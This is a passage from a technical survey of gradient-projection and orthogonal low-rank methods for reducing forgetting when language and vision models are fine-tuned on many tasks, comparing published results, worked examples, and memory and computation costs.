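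The difficulty is recognising a rephrased prompt without also matching unrelated ones. HoReN scales every key and query to length 1, so that only direction counts. It then moves the query slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles, a step borrowed from Hopfield networks, which retrieve stored patterns from partial or noisy versions. If q is the query and the rows of K are the keys, the step is:

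q ← normalise(0.9q + 0.1 × normalise(softmax(20qKᵀ)K))

A rephrased prompt usually resembles one key much more than the others, so the Hopfield step moves it towards that key. An unrelated prompt moves less because its weights are similar across many keys. On 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1, scaling raised generalization from 0.07 to 0.33, and the Hopfield step raised it to 0.93. HoReN applies the step only once because repeating it many times would pull even unrelated prompts towards stored edits.

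After 50,000 ZsRE edits, accuracy on the edited questions, generalization and locality were all above 0.89. Adding an entry doesn't change any weights, so leakage and weight growth can't accumulate, but mistaken matches can. On WikiBigEdit, where the unrelated questions share subjects and relations with the edits, locality was lower, at 0.63 to 0.68 after 500 to 3,000 edits, compared with 0.17 to 0.27 for AlphaEdit.

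HoReN's memory grows by about 4 million parameters per 1,000 edits. At 50,000 edits it reaches roughly 200 million parameters, about 2.5% of the size of LLaMA-3.1. HoReN also treats each edit as independent, and Fang, Xie and Ran leave for future work questions that require combining several edits.

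## Does projection work for fine-tuning language models on many tasks?

Projection often reduces forgetting when language models learn a series of tasks, but its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning ranges from large to none. Much of the gain in recent methods comes from other components. The earlier methods are hard to apply directly because the gradients of a model with billions of weights are too large to store, pretraining data are usually unavailable, and optimisers such as Adam change the update after projection.

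### Keeping low-rank updates apart

LoRA reduces the first problem because it freezes a layer's weights W and trains only a matrix AB that is added to them. B reduces the input to r numbers, and A turns these into a change in the output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, r = 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, give each task its own pair of matrices and freeze the earlier pairs. Their method, O-LoRA, assumes that the columns of an old A roughly span the gradients of that task. While learning task t, it therefore adds a penalty for overlap:

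λ(‖A₁ᵀAₜ‖² + … + ‖Aₜ₋₁ᵀAₜ‖²)

The penalty is zero when every column of the new A is orthogonal to every column of the old A matrices, but old outputs can still change. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Task 1's update adds the first input to the first output, so A₁ is (1, 0) and B₁ is (1, 0). Task 2's update adds the first input to the second output, so A₂ is (0, 1) and B₂ is (1, 0). A₁ and A₂ are orthogonal, but the old input (1, 0) now gives a different second output.

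*InfLoRA* (Liang and Li, 2024) restricts B instead. Before each task, it removes the part of the new task's layer inputs that lies in the protected subspace, as GPM does, and uses the top r directions of what remains as the rows of B. It then freezes B and trains only A. For any input x in the protected subspace, Bx = 0, so ABx = 0 whatever values A takes.

The choice of r limits what the new task can learn. In the earlier GPM example, the second task's two inputs leave remainders of (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With r = 1, B is (0, 1, 0), and training can change the output for the first new input but not for the second.

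Liang and Li built InfLoRA for vision transformers, whereas Wang, Chen and colleagues tested O-LoRA on T5-large, a language model with about 770 million parameters. The first benchmark has five text-classification tasks, and the second adds ten more language tasks. The table gives final accuracy, averaged over three task orders:

| Method | 5 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA pair, reused for every task | 43.7% | 1.6% |
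| New LoRA pair for each task, no penalty | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| Replay of stored examples | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| LFPT5, which replays generated examples | 72.7% | 69.2% |
| ProgPrompt, which needs the task label | 75.1% | 77.9% |
| All tasks together | 80.0% | 76.5% |

Most of O-LoRA's advantage over reusing a single pair of LoRA matrices comes from giving each task a new pair and freezing the old ones. The orthogonality penalty adds 9 points on five tasks and 8 on fifteen. On fifteen tasks, O-LoRA scored almost the same as LFPT5. The paper's text reports an improvement of more than 24% over LFPT5 on five tasks, but its table shows 3.1 points.

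An orthogonality constraint can also stop a model from using what it learns on one task to improve on related tasks. *Soft Orthogonal Low-Rank Adaptation for Knowledge Sharing* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the constraint for this reason and reports better results on T5-large and LLaMA2-7B.

### Projecting the gradients of LoRA weights

Another option is to apply ordinary gradient projection to the LoRA matrices. *Beyond Retention* (Meng, 2026) does this with orthogonal subspace wake-up (OSW). OSW keeps a few examples from each old task. Before a new task, it copies the model, trains the copy briefly on these examples, and records the gradients of the LoRA weights. It then finds the main directions of these gradients with SVD, removes them from each gradient from the new task, and passes the result to the AdamW optimiser.

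OSW shares two weaknesses with earlier methods. Like GEM, it relies on loss gradients, which can be close to zero on tasks the model has learned well. Like OGD, it does not update its recorded directions as the weights change.

Meng trained a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters on four tasks in turn, with 700 steps for each. The final scores were:

| Task | Plain LoRA | Replay | Wake-up without projection | OSW |
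|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a text's stance | 63.0 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 61.0 |
| Summarising meetings | 29.7 | 33.8 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
| Python code | 10.50 | 8.37 | 8.42 | 10.57 |
| Science questions (the last task) | 73.0 | 67.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 |

Meng concludes that only OSW protects coding, which the paper calls "structural safety" (unrelated to refusing harmful requests). But OSW's lead over plain LoRA on code is only 0.07 points, and plain LoRA did better on both earlier tasks. The scores also seem noisy, judging by the wake-up column. In the published algorithm, the wake-up phase changes only a temporary copy, so without projection it should give the same model as plain LoRA, but the two differ by 12 points on the first task.

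Replay harmed coding performance in this experiment. The model also learned the last task less well with replay, perhaps because replayed examples took up part of each task's training.

### Estimating the gradients of pretraining

For a language model, the most important earlier task is usually pretraining. In a test by Wang, Chen and colleagues, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. After learning five classification tasks with one reused LoRA pair, it scored 23.3%, slightly below chance. With O-LoRA it scored 33.6%, so separating the new tasks from one another preserved much of the model's general knowledge, even though O-LoRA doesn't protect that knowledge directly.

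Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, try to protect pretrained knowledge directly. Their method, EOUPCT, has the original model generate text to replace the missing pretraining data. A soft prompt, a short sequence of trainable vectors, steers what the model generates.

Ordinary generation picks a single token at each position, which prevents gradients from flowing back to the prompt. EOUPCT instead produces a weighted average of all the token embeddings at each position, using weights from the model's predictions and some random noise. It then runs the original and fine-tuned models on the resulting sequence and measures the mean squared difference between their internal representations. It uses the gradient of this difference as an estimate of the pretraining gradient.

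Training on a new task has four parts:

1. EOUPCT takes a trial step on the new task and adjusts the prompt to find text on which this step would move the model furthest from the original. A penalty discourages it from finding the same pretraining gradient as in earlier tasks.
2. It projects the new task's gradient and the estimated pretraining gradient away from the stored gradients of earlier fine-tuning tasks.
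3. If the two projected gradients conflict, it removes from the new gradient its component along the pretraining gradient, as A-GEM does with old examples.
4. It adds the two gradients and takes a descent step.

For example, suppose the second part leaves a new gradient of (3, −1) and a pretraining gradient of (0, 1). Their dot product is negative, so the third part changes the new gradient to (3, 0), and the total is (3, 1). The step improves the new task and moves the model back towards the original on the generated text, so EOUPCT is a form of distillation as well as projection.

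The estimate is weakest before the first fine-tuning step, when the model is still identical to the pretrained one. The difference between the two models and its gradient are then both zero, so EOUPCT can begin protecting pretrained knowledge only after fine-tuning has changed the weights.

The main experiment used six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and 15 tasks from SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. The table averages the published scores over three task orders. The task score is ROUGE, which measures overlap with reference answers. MMLU loss is the average drop in MMLU score, in percentage points, across three groups of subjects.

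| Model | Task score: LoRA | Task score: O-LoRA | Task score: EOUPCT | MMLU loss: LoRA | MMLU loss: O-LoRA | MMLU loss: EOUPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 49.4 | 49.6 | 52.2 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 44.8 | 47.6 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama3, 8B | 36.7 | 44.6 | 50.2 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama3, 3B | 40.2 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemma2, 9B | 40.8 | 45.2 | 53.9 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 3.0 |
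| Gemma2, 2B | 32.9 | 38.7 | 48.6 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |

EOUPCT had the highest task score on every model and in every order. It also beat three other LoRA methods, including GainLoRA, which *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced. But MMLU tests knowledge, so these scores don't show whether the models also kept behavior learned in safety training, such as refusing dangerous requests.

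Projection accounts for part of the improvement. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, in one task order, removing the projection against pretraining gradients lowered the task score from 50.7 to 47.4 and increased the drop on MMLU's science subjects from 0.7 to 3.0 points. Removing the projection against earlier fine-tuning tasks did slightly more damage, even on MMLU.

The main comparison doesn't include replay. Text similar to the pretraining data is often easy to find, and CrispEdit needed only about 100 text samples to preserve general abilities during model editing. Mixing some public text into the fine-tuning data would be much simpler than EOUPCT, and it should be the first baseline to try.

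### How Adam undoes a projection

Adam scales each weight's step separately, so its update can have a component in the protected subspace even when the projected gradient has none. This is easiest to see on the first step, when Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its absolute value, leaving only the sign.

Suppose the protected direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the new gradient is (5, 0). The component along the protected direction is 3, so projection leaves (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). Adam turns this into (1, −1) before multiplying by the learning rate. The dot product of (1, −1) with (0.6, 0.8) is −0.2, so the step again has a component along the protected direction.

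Projecting Adam's output fixes this. Removing the component that Adam introduced along (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.12, −0.84). Adam-NSCL and SGP already project Adam's output, but OSW projects only before the optimiser step. OSW's optimiser, AdamW, can also apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights along protected directions.

InfLoRA avoids the problem by freezing the matrix B, which maps protected inputs to zero. Adam's rescaling of the entries of A therefore doesn't affect the output for those inputs.

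### Muon-OGD and FOGO

Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices. If SVD factors the accumulated gradient as UΣVᵀ, Muon drops Σ and steps along UVᵀ, so the update has the same size in every singular direction. In practice, it approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.

Whether Muon undoes a projection depends on the constraint. With GPM's constraint, every row of the gradient is orthogonal to the protected inputs. The rows of Muon's update, UVᵀ, are combinations of those rows, so they stay orthogonal as long as the accumulated gradient contains nothing from before the projection.

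Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Muon-OGD*, use a constraint that Muon can break. They protect the strongest singular directions of the pretrained weights, following *Sculpting Subspaces*, which introduced orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT). If the columns of L are the protected output directions and those of R the protected input directions, the update Δ must satisfy:

LᵀΔR = 0

This needs no pretraining data, but the strongest directions in the weights aren't necessarily the ones that ordinary text uses most.

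Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the protected directions are the first input and the first output. The constraint then protects only the top-left weight. If the gradient has rows (5, 2) and (2, 1), ordinary projection changes them to (0, 2) and (2, 1). Muon then changes these rows to about (−0.24, 0.97) and (0.97, 0.24), so the protected weight still moves.

Muon-OGD includes both requirements in one problem:

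minimise ⟨G, Δ⟩ subject to ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ η and LᵀΔR = 0

Here G is the accumulated gradient, ⟨G, Δ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖Δ‖₂ is the largest singular value of the update Δ. The solution adds a correction to G before Muon processes it. In the example, the correction changes the top-left entry from 5 to 1, which gives rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). Muon turns these into (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the protected weight doesn't change because its entry in the update is 0.

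Muon-OGD usually refines the correction only once or twice per step, so the constraint holds only approximately. The constraint is also weaker than GPM's. In the example, the final update still changes the second output whenever the first input is active.

The table shows average accuracy after the last task. Plain fine-tuning here trains the whole model. TRACE has eight tasks, including arithmetic and coding. The Qwen2.5 models learned coding, mathematics and medicine in turn.

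| Model and benchmark | Plain fine-tuning | O-LoRA | OSFT | Muon-OGD | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, 5 tasks | 28.5% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| T5-large, 15 tasks | 7.4% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, TRACE | 23.0% | 41.3% | 48.4% | 49.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B, 3 tasks | 27.8% | 27.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5, 3B, 3 tasks | 36.6% | 34.8% | 40.9% | 43.8% | – |

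Muon-OGD leads in every row, but not always because it forgets less. On the smaller Qwen2.5 model, final coding accuracy was about the same as with plain fine-tuning (14.9% and 15.0%), and most of the gain came from mathematics. On the larger model, Muon-OGD clearly preserved more coding ability, with 32.9% accuracy compared with 19.1%.

These comparisons also leave out Muon without a projection, so Muon itself could explain some of the lead. Another experiment makes this plausible. In *FOGO*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a small pretrained image network on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in turn. Just replacing Adam with Muon raised accuracy from 83.3% to 87.8% and cut forgetting from 15.5 to 9.4 points.

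Their own optimiser, FOGO, applies its corrections after Muon's equalisation. It compresses each row of the update with a random matrix, which roughly preserves the distances between rows. It keeps a small set of representative directions and freezes the most important ones at the end of each task. If a later update overlaps too much with a frozen direction, FOGO subtracts some of the overlap and finds a small change to the full-size update that has about the same effect.

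A second version protects whole subspaces by finding the main directions Q of each task's updates, without compression, and removing the part of later updates that lies along them. It removes this part both before and after assembling the final update, so no later correction can put it back. Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as exactly orthogonal to Q, but their formula includes weight decay, so this is true only when the decay is zero.

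They tested the subspace version on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, where it scored 72.1% and GPM 70.7%. The difference is about the size of FOGO's standard deviation over four runs. For language, they used the compressed version to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that takes images as input, on ten types of visual question:

| Optimiser | Average accuracy | Total forgetting over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
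| AdamW | 60.7% | 18.1 points |
| Muon | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| FOGO | 62.5% | 7.1 points |

All three rows use the same mixture of LoRA modules, so this comparison isolates the optimiser's effect better than the Muon-OGD results do. Muon alone made almost no difference. FOGO helped modestly, since the forgetting figure is a total across tasks and even AdamW lost only about two points per task.

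### Octopus: old weights, new data

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *The Octopus* to O-LoRA's assumption that LoRA weights from earlier tasks can substitute for those tasks' gradients. The weights reflect the whole path from the pretrained model to a task's solution, while the gradient at that solution may point in a different direction. Computing that gradient normally requires data from the earlier task.

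Octopus uses the new task's data instead. If θⱼ is the model's weights after task j, and Δ is the new LoRA update, the penalty is the sum over old tasks of:

∇L_new(θⱼ)·Δ

This is an odd choice, because ∇L_new is the gradient of the new task's loss, and moving against it is how the model learns the new task. The published penalty also has no square or absolute value, so minimising it as written would push the update further in the direction that ordinary training already takes.

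Octopus, applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B, nevertheless did well on UCIT, a sequence of six image-and-language tasks. For each task, it first trains without constraints, then on a small part of the same data with the orthogonality penalty and a penalty on the size of the LoRA weights. Final average accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 48.1% for plain sequential LoRA, 58.4% for O-LoRA, 68.4% for replay and 72.5% for training on all the tasks together.

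The ablations suggest that the other parts of the recipe matter at least as much as the orthogonality penalty:

| Version of Octopus | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.0% | +0.4 |
| Orthogonal to old LoRA weights, as in O-LoRA | 66.7% | −2.5 |
| Orthogonal to gradients on old data | 62.3% | −9.0 |
| No penalty on the size of the weights | 64.8% | −8.6 |
| No unconstrained first stage | 61.2% | −1.3 |

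Orthogonality to old LoRA weights scored 66.7% within this training scheme, 8 points more than O-LoRA itself. The paper's derivation supports using gradients on old data, but these did much worse than gradients on new data. Guan and colleagues attribute this to gradients on old data being weak and unstable once the model has learned a task. That is plausible and matches GEM's difficulty just after a task switch, but it doesn't explain why gradients on new data work.

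### Spectral imbalance

How an update's magnitude is spread across directions may matter as much as the directions themselves. Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation*, found that a few large singular values dominate LoRA updates, and that this imbalance grows during training. They argue that the dominant directions damage old knowledge more and are also easier for later tasks to damage.

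To test this, they trained a separate LoRA update for each task and added the updates together. The merged model kept more of what each update had learned when they first replaced all the singular values in an update with their mean. But this also makes the update smaller. For example, the squares of 9 and 1 sum to 82, while the squares of 5 and 5 sum to 50. A second test controlled for this by matching the size of the interfering updates, and updates with equal singular values again retained more of what they had learned.

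EBLoRA writes each update as sUVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are orthonormal and the single number s sets the strength of every direction. It also keeps U orthogonal to stored gradient directions from old tasks. The optimiser's step can break both conditions, so EBLoRA projects before and after it and then makes the columns orthonormal again.

Gu and colleagues tested a LLaVA model on the six UCIT tasks, adding one component at a time:

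| Method | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 61.4% | −15.4 |
| Orthonormal directions, each with its own strength | 68.1% | −7.1 |
| The same strength for every direction | 70.2% | −5.1 |
| Adding orthogonality to old gradients | 72.1% | −2.6 |
| Adding different starting strengths by depth | 72.8% | −2.0 |

Orthogonality to old tasks contributed 1.9 of the 11.4 points. Equal singular values contributed 2.1, so spectral imbalance explains only part of the forgetting, less than the paper's title suggests. The largest gain, 6.7 points, came from using orthonormal directions. Muon also equalises singular values, but in each step rather than in the total update, so methods built on it may share some of this benefit.

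### Comparisons with plain LoRA and replay

Projection does not reliably beat plain fine-tuning. O-LoRA scored lower than plain LoRA on the 3-billion-parameter Llama3, and lower than plain full fine-tuning on both Qwen2.5 models. OSW did worse than plain LoRA on half of its tasks. Methods that combine projection with another technique have stronger results, such as EOUPCT, which adds distillation, and Octopus, which adds size penalties.

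Baseline scores also vary between papers. Plain LoRA scored 48.1% on UCIT in the Octopus paper and 61.4% in the EBLoRA paper, although both used the same six tasks. This 13-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between competing methods, so we can't tell which method is best by comparing scores from different papers.

Results against replay are mixed. O-LoRA beat replay by 15 to 18 points on T5-large. But this replay baseline trained the whole model and still did worse than training new LoRA pairs without any penalty, which suggests it was weak. Octopus beat replay by 2.6 points. Replay beat OSW by 15 points on stance and 7 on summaries, but lost on the other two tasks.

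None of these language-model comparisons gives projection and replay the same budget for training time and storage. The closest evidence on cost comes from Nguyen and colleagues' image experiment:

| Method | Accuracy | Forgetting | Extra memory | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOGO | 87.9% | 6.8 points | 0.55 MB | 9.8 minutes |
| Replay with Adam | 87.5% | 9.8 points | 57.4 MB | 8.2 minutes |
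| Replay with Muon | 89.2% | 7.6 points | 57.4 MB | 8.9 minutes |
| Replay with FOGO | 90.2% | 4.2 points | 58.0 MB | 10.4 minutes |

FOGO used about a hundredth as much memory as replay with Muon, which was slightly more accurate and took less time. The accuracy differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which were about 3 points for FOGO and 2 for replay with Muon. Using replay and FOGO together gave the best average scores and took only 1% more memory than replay alone.

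## What runs out as tasks accumulate and models grow?

A handful of very different tasks can use up most of a network's free directions. On large models, OGD needs an impractical amount of storage after a single task, while OWM and GPM store at most about as many numbers as the model has weights. The extra computation is usually manageable, except in GEM, which runs a backward pass for every old task.

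### A budget for directions

If a layer has d inputs and each task adds r directions to its protected subspace, the layer is full after d/r tasks. In GPM's ten-task CIFAR-100 run, the first dense layer had 1,024 inputs and gained about 77 protected directions per task, so it would have filled up after about 13 tasks.

Overlap between tasks extends this budget. Even if tasks are unrelated, a protected subspace that covers half of a layer's directions should capture about half of a new task's energy by chance. Each task then adds roughly a fixed share, r/d, of the directions that remain, and the number still free after n tasks is:

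d(1 − r/d)ⁿ

GPM's results on permuted digits fit this formula well. The first layer had 784 inputs, and the first task used 81 directions. The formula predicts 520 protected directions after ten tasks, and Saha and colleagues counted 543. It predicts that the tenth task would add 30 directions, and the task added 31. The additions did not shrink like this in the dense layers of the CIFAR-100 network, probably because the threshold rose with every task.

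In the same run on digits, a hidden layer with 100 inputs was full after six tasks. The network could still learn with that layer full because its first layer could keep changing, and its average accuracy after ten tasks was 93.9%.

The table shows how much of its maximum memory GPM had used by the end of each benchmark. Wide layers count for more in these figures because each of their directions has more entries.

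| Benchmark | Tasks | Share of maximum memory |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 10 | 69% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 | 55% |
| Split miniImageNet | 20 | 76% |
| Five datasets | 5 | 78% |

In the last two rows, which come from nearly the same network, five dissimilar datasets took up slightly more space than 20 sets of similar photographs, even with a lower threshold. Saha and colleagues warn that the size of the network will limit GPM on sequences of hundreds of such tasks, because no new learning is possible once the space is full. This slightly overstates the limit in their own set-up, where each task has an unconstrained output layer. One could still train new classifiers on a full network's frozen features, although their accuracy would depend on how well those features suited the new task.

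### OWM's projector rank and accuracy

Zeng and colleagues measure a layer's remaining capacity by the rank of OWM's projector P, the number of directions still open. Counting the rank would require a cut-off below which singular values count as zero, so they add up P's singular values instead. With α = 1, for example, three directions with energies of 100, 9 and 1 add up to about 0.61 of a free direction.

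They tested this measure in two experiments on Chinese characters. In one, classifiers with hidden layers of different sizes each learned 100 characters in sequence. In the other, a classifier with 50 hidden units learned a growing number of characters. In both, accuracy held steady up to a point and then declined, closely following the loss of rank.

This supports the idea of a budget, but a smaller network or more classes would make the problem harder even without projection. Training the same classifiers on all the characters together would have separated the two effects.

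The number of tasks can also far exceed the number of input features. The classifier that learned 3,755 characters one at a time had 1,024 features. If each character had needed just one new direction, the first layer would have run out of directions after 1,024 characters. It still reached about 92% accuracy, so either the characters must have shared most of their directions or the soft projector must have let enough of each update through.

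Zeng and colleagues suggest adding layers to a network near its limit. They also suggest raising α or gradually discounting old inputs, either of which weakens the protection of old tasks.

### Free directions that a new task barely uses

The number of free directions overstates the room for learning if the new task's inputs have little energy along them. *BISECT* (2026) proves a bound for low-rank updates that use r free directions. If the new inputs have energy of at most ε along each of these directions, the gradient of the trained weights is at most √(rε) times the gradient at the layer's output.

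Suppose a new input is (10, 0.1) and the first axis is protected. Projection leaves about 1% of the gradient's length. A higher learning rate could compensate, but raising the output by 1 would require increasing the second weight by 10. That would also raise the output by 1 for any old input whose second entry is 0.1. When tasks are related, learning through weak directions can therefore interfere with old answers as much as it helps the new task.

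An experiment in *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* is more encouraging. Its method, NuSA-CL, applies SVD to CLIP's current weights before each task, trains only within the weakest directions, and merges the result into the weights. The table compares training in the weakest and strongest directions over a sequence of 11 image datasets:

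| Directions trained per layer | New-task accuracy: weakest | New-task accuracy: strongest | Forgetting: weakest | Forgetting: strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 78.1% | 79.7% | 1.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 128 | 85.2% | 85.5% | 2.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 256 | 87.3% | 87.5% | 5.1 points | 5.4 points |

With 128 directions, using the weakest ones lowered accuracy on new tasks by only 0.3 points and reduced forgetting by nearly 2 points. This result is consistent with *BISECT* because the weakest directions of the weights aren't necessarily the weakest directions of the inputs.

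### Long task sequences

NuSA-CL's longest test divided CIFAR-100 into 50 tasks. Final accuracy fell from 74.5% with 10 tasks to 73.8% with 20 and 71.9% with 50. CLIP without further training scored about 66%.

The number of free directions hardly changed. In the output matrices of the image encoder's attention layers, 95% of the weights' energy took up an average of 447.4 of 768 directions before training and 447.7 after 49 tasks. After ten of the more varied datasets, the figure was 454.4. The paper concludes that the null space does not run out, but acknowledges that much longer sequences might still exhaust it.

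However, this measure tracks the energy of the weights, and old tasks may depend on directions where that energy is low. Later tasks could repeatedly overwrite the same low-energy directions without raising the count. GPM would have blocked updates along a direction once a task's inputs used it enough.

Other tests were longer, such as OWM's 100 permuted-digit tasks and NSP²'s 100 tasks from ImageNet-R, but each drew all its tasks from one dataset. None of these experiments covers hundreds of dissimilar tasks, the case that Saha and colleagues warn about. For language models, O-LoRA and EOUPCT were tested on at most 15 fine-tuning tasks. AlphaEdit has been tested on thousands of edits, but its projector never changes, and growth in the weights explains its failures better than a shortage of directions.

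### Storage by formula

In the table, N is the number of weights in the model, T is the number of tasks learned, d is the number of inputs to a layer, and q is the number of protected directions in that layer.

| Method | Numbers stored | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | Number of examples × size of each | None with a fixed memory |
| OGD | kTN, with k gradients per task | With every task |
| OWM | d² per layer | None |
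| GPM | dq per layer | Until q reaches d |
| AlphaEdit | 2d² per edited layer | None |

AlphaEdit needs two matrices for each edited layer: the projector P and the running total KₚKₚᵀ for earlier edits. The table excludes the gradients for earlier tasks that GEM holds during training.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 shows what these formulas mean in practice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives it 32 blocks, a width of 4,096 and a feed-forward width of 14,336. Each block has four distinct layer inputs. Those to the query, key and value matrices, to the attention output matrix and to the first two feed-forward matrices each have 4,096 entries. The input to the last feed-forward matrix has 14,336. Full-rank bases for all of them would contain:

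32 × (3 × 4,096² + 14,336²) ≈ 8.2 billion numbers

That is about as many numbers as the model has parameters, and the last feed-forward matrices account for 80% of those numbers. The ratio is similar for the larger Llama 3 models, with 82 billion numbers for the 70-billion-parameter version and 459 billion for the 405-billion one.

OWM needs this much from the start, although its projectors are symmetric, so storing half of each would be enough. For GPM, 8.2 billion is an upper limit. Once a layer has more protected directions than free ones, GPM could store the free ones instead, which define the same projection. This would halve its peak to 4.1 billion numbers. AlphaEdit edits only five layers of this model and needs 2.1 billion.

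OGD needs far more memory. With 200 gradients per task, the number Farajtabar and colleagues used for digit classification, it would store 1.6 trillion numbers per task for an 8-billion-parameter model, or 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. Training only LoRA weights would make each gradient much smaller.

Stored text takes much less space. A 1,000-token text needs 1,000 numbers, so the space for 8.2 billion numbers could hold about 8 million such texts. For language models, saving storage is therefore a poor reason to choose full-size projection over replay. A better reason is that the old data may be private or no longer available.

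Finding the directions can also take a lot of temporary storage, as Peng, Liu and colleagues point out for vision-language models. In a language model, each layer receives an input vector for every token, so 125 texts of 1,000 tokens would produce 125,000 vectors, or 1.8 billion numbers for the last feed-forward matrix in one layer. Adding each vector to a running covariance as it arrives means storing 206 million numbers, however long the texts are.

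Random compression, as in FOGO, can reduce storage further. The length of a compressed vector depends on the precision required and grows only logarithmically with the number of vectors compared. But Nguyen and colleagues considered the compressed version insufficient for training from scratch without replay. The uncompressed version they used for CIFAR-100 took 13.5 MB, slightly more than GPM's 12.9 MB.

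### Computation per step and per task

The total training times on ten permuted-digit tasks reflect how much work each method does at every step:

| Method | Extra work per step | Extra work per task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | One matrix product per layer | SVD of sampled inputs | 245 s |
| OWM | One matrix product per layer | Projector updates from all batches | 396 s |
| GEM | A backward pass for each old task | Storing examples | 1,639 s |
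| OGD | A dot product with every stored gradient | Computing and orthogonalising gradients | 1,658 s |

For GPM and OWM, the computation per step doesn't depend on the number of tasks. For a layer with d inputs and m outputs, multiplying the gradient by a precomputed d × d projection takes md² multiplications. Training on one token takes about 3md, since each weight is used once in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. The projection therefore takes as much computation as training on d/3 tokens, or about 2,300 tokens when averaged over all the weights in the blocks of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. This adds about 2% to the computation with batches of 100,000 tokens, but more than doubles it with batches of 2,000.

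By the same estimate, projecting against 200 stored OGD gradients takes only as much computation as training on about 130 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues call OGD's projection prohibitive for large models. The main difficulty is memory traffic rather than arithmetic, because the hardware would have to read 1.6 trillion stored numbers at every step for each old task.

Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, try to make OGD more efficient. Their method, SFAO, compares each new gradient with a random sample of the stored ones, then accepts, projects or discards it according to the highest similarity. They report that SFAO uses 90% less memory and that training is at most 8% slower than plain training.

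The sampling speeds up only the comparison, because the published projection still uses all the stored gradients. The rule can also accept a harmful update. For example, a new gradient of (1, 0) matches a stored gradient of (1, 0), so SFAO could accept it even if it conflicts with another stored gradient, (−1, 1).

On split MNIST, SFAO averaged 80.5%, compared with 75.7% for plain training and 68.0% for OGD. On three permuted-digit tasks it averaged 79.4%, slightly below both OGD (80.1%) and plain training (80.3%). These results don't show that SFAO keeps OGD's benefits with fewer resources.

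The computation done once per task is usually less of a constraint. Updating the stored directions took 0.2% of GPM's total time on permuted digits and 6% on the five datasets. The number of operations in an SVD grows with d³, but for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, even 10d³ operations for every layer input would take only as much arithmetic as training on about 40,000 tokens. GPUs perform SVD much less efficiently than ordinary training, so it would take longer than the same amount of training arithmetic.

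Collecting the inputs can take longer than decomposing them. In the CLIP experiments, InfLoRA needed about 81 minutes of set-up, while NuSA-CL, which decomposes the weights and needs no data, took less than one minute. The matrices were at most 768 entries wide, so most of InfLoRA's set-up time probably went to running the training data through the model. InfLoRA's final accuracy was slightly higher (83.6% versus 82.8%).

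### Do wider layers leave more room?

If each task needs the same number of directions in a wider layer, doubling the width doubles the number of tasks that fit. But a wider layer's inputs may spread over more directions.

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, measured this spread in LLaMA-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters, trained with eight different feed-forward widths. They computed the covariance of the inputs to the last feed-forward matrix and summarised its eigenvalues λ in two ways:

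hard rank = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

soft rank = exp(−Σp ln p), where p = λ/Σλ

Hard rank mostly reflects the strongest directions, while soft rank also reflects the many weaker ones. For example, eigenvalues of 100, 9 and 1 give a hard rank of 1.2 and a soft rank of 1.4. In the largest model, widening the layer from 768 to 6,144 raised the hard rank from 20 to 80 and the soft rank from 221 to 1,777.

Across the three models, doubling the width multiplied the soft rank by about 1.8 to 2.1, but the hard rank by only 1.3 to 1.5. The hard-rank trend was noisy, and in two of the models width explained only about a quarter of the variation.

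Whether extra width helps therefore depends on how much of the tail a method protects. Jha and Reagen report that the k-th largest eigenvalue in models like LLaMA typically falls in proportion to 1/k raised to a power between 1.1 and 1.3. With a power of 1.2, a threshold would protect the following share of a layer's directions:

| Layer inputs | Threshold of 0.95 | Threshold of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
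| 3,072 | 36% | 80% |
| 14,336 | 24% | 73% |

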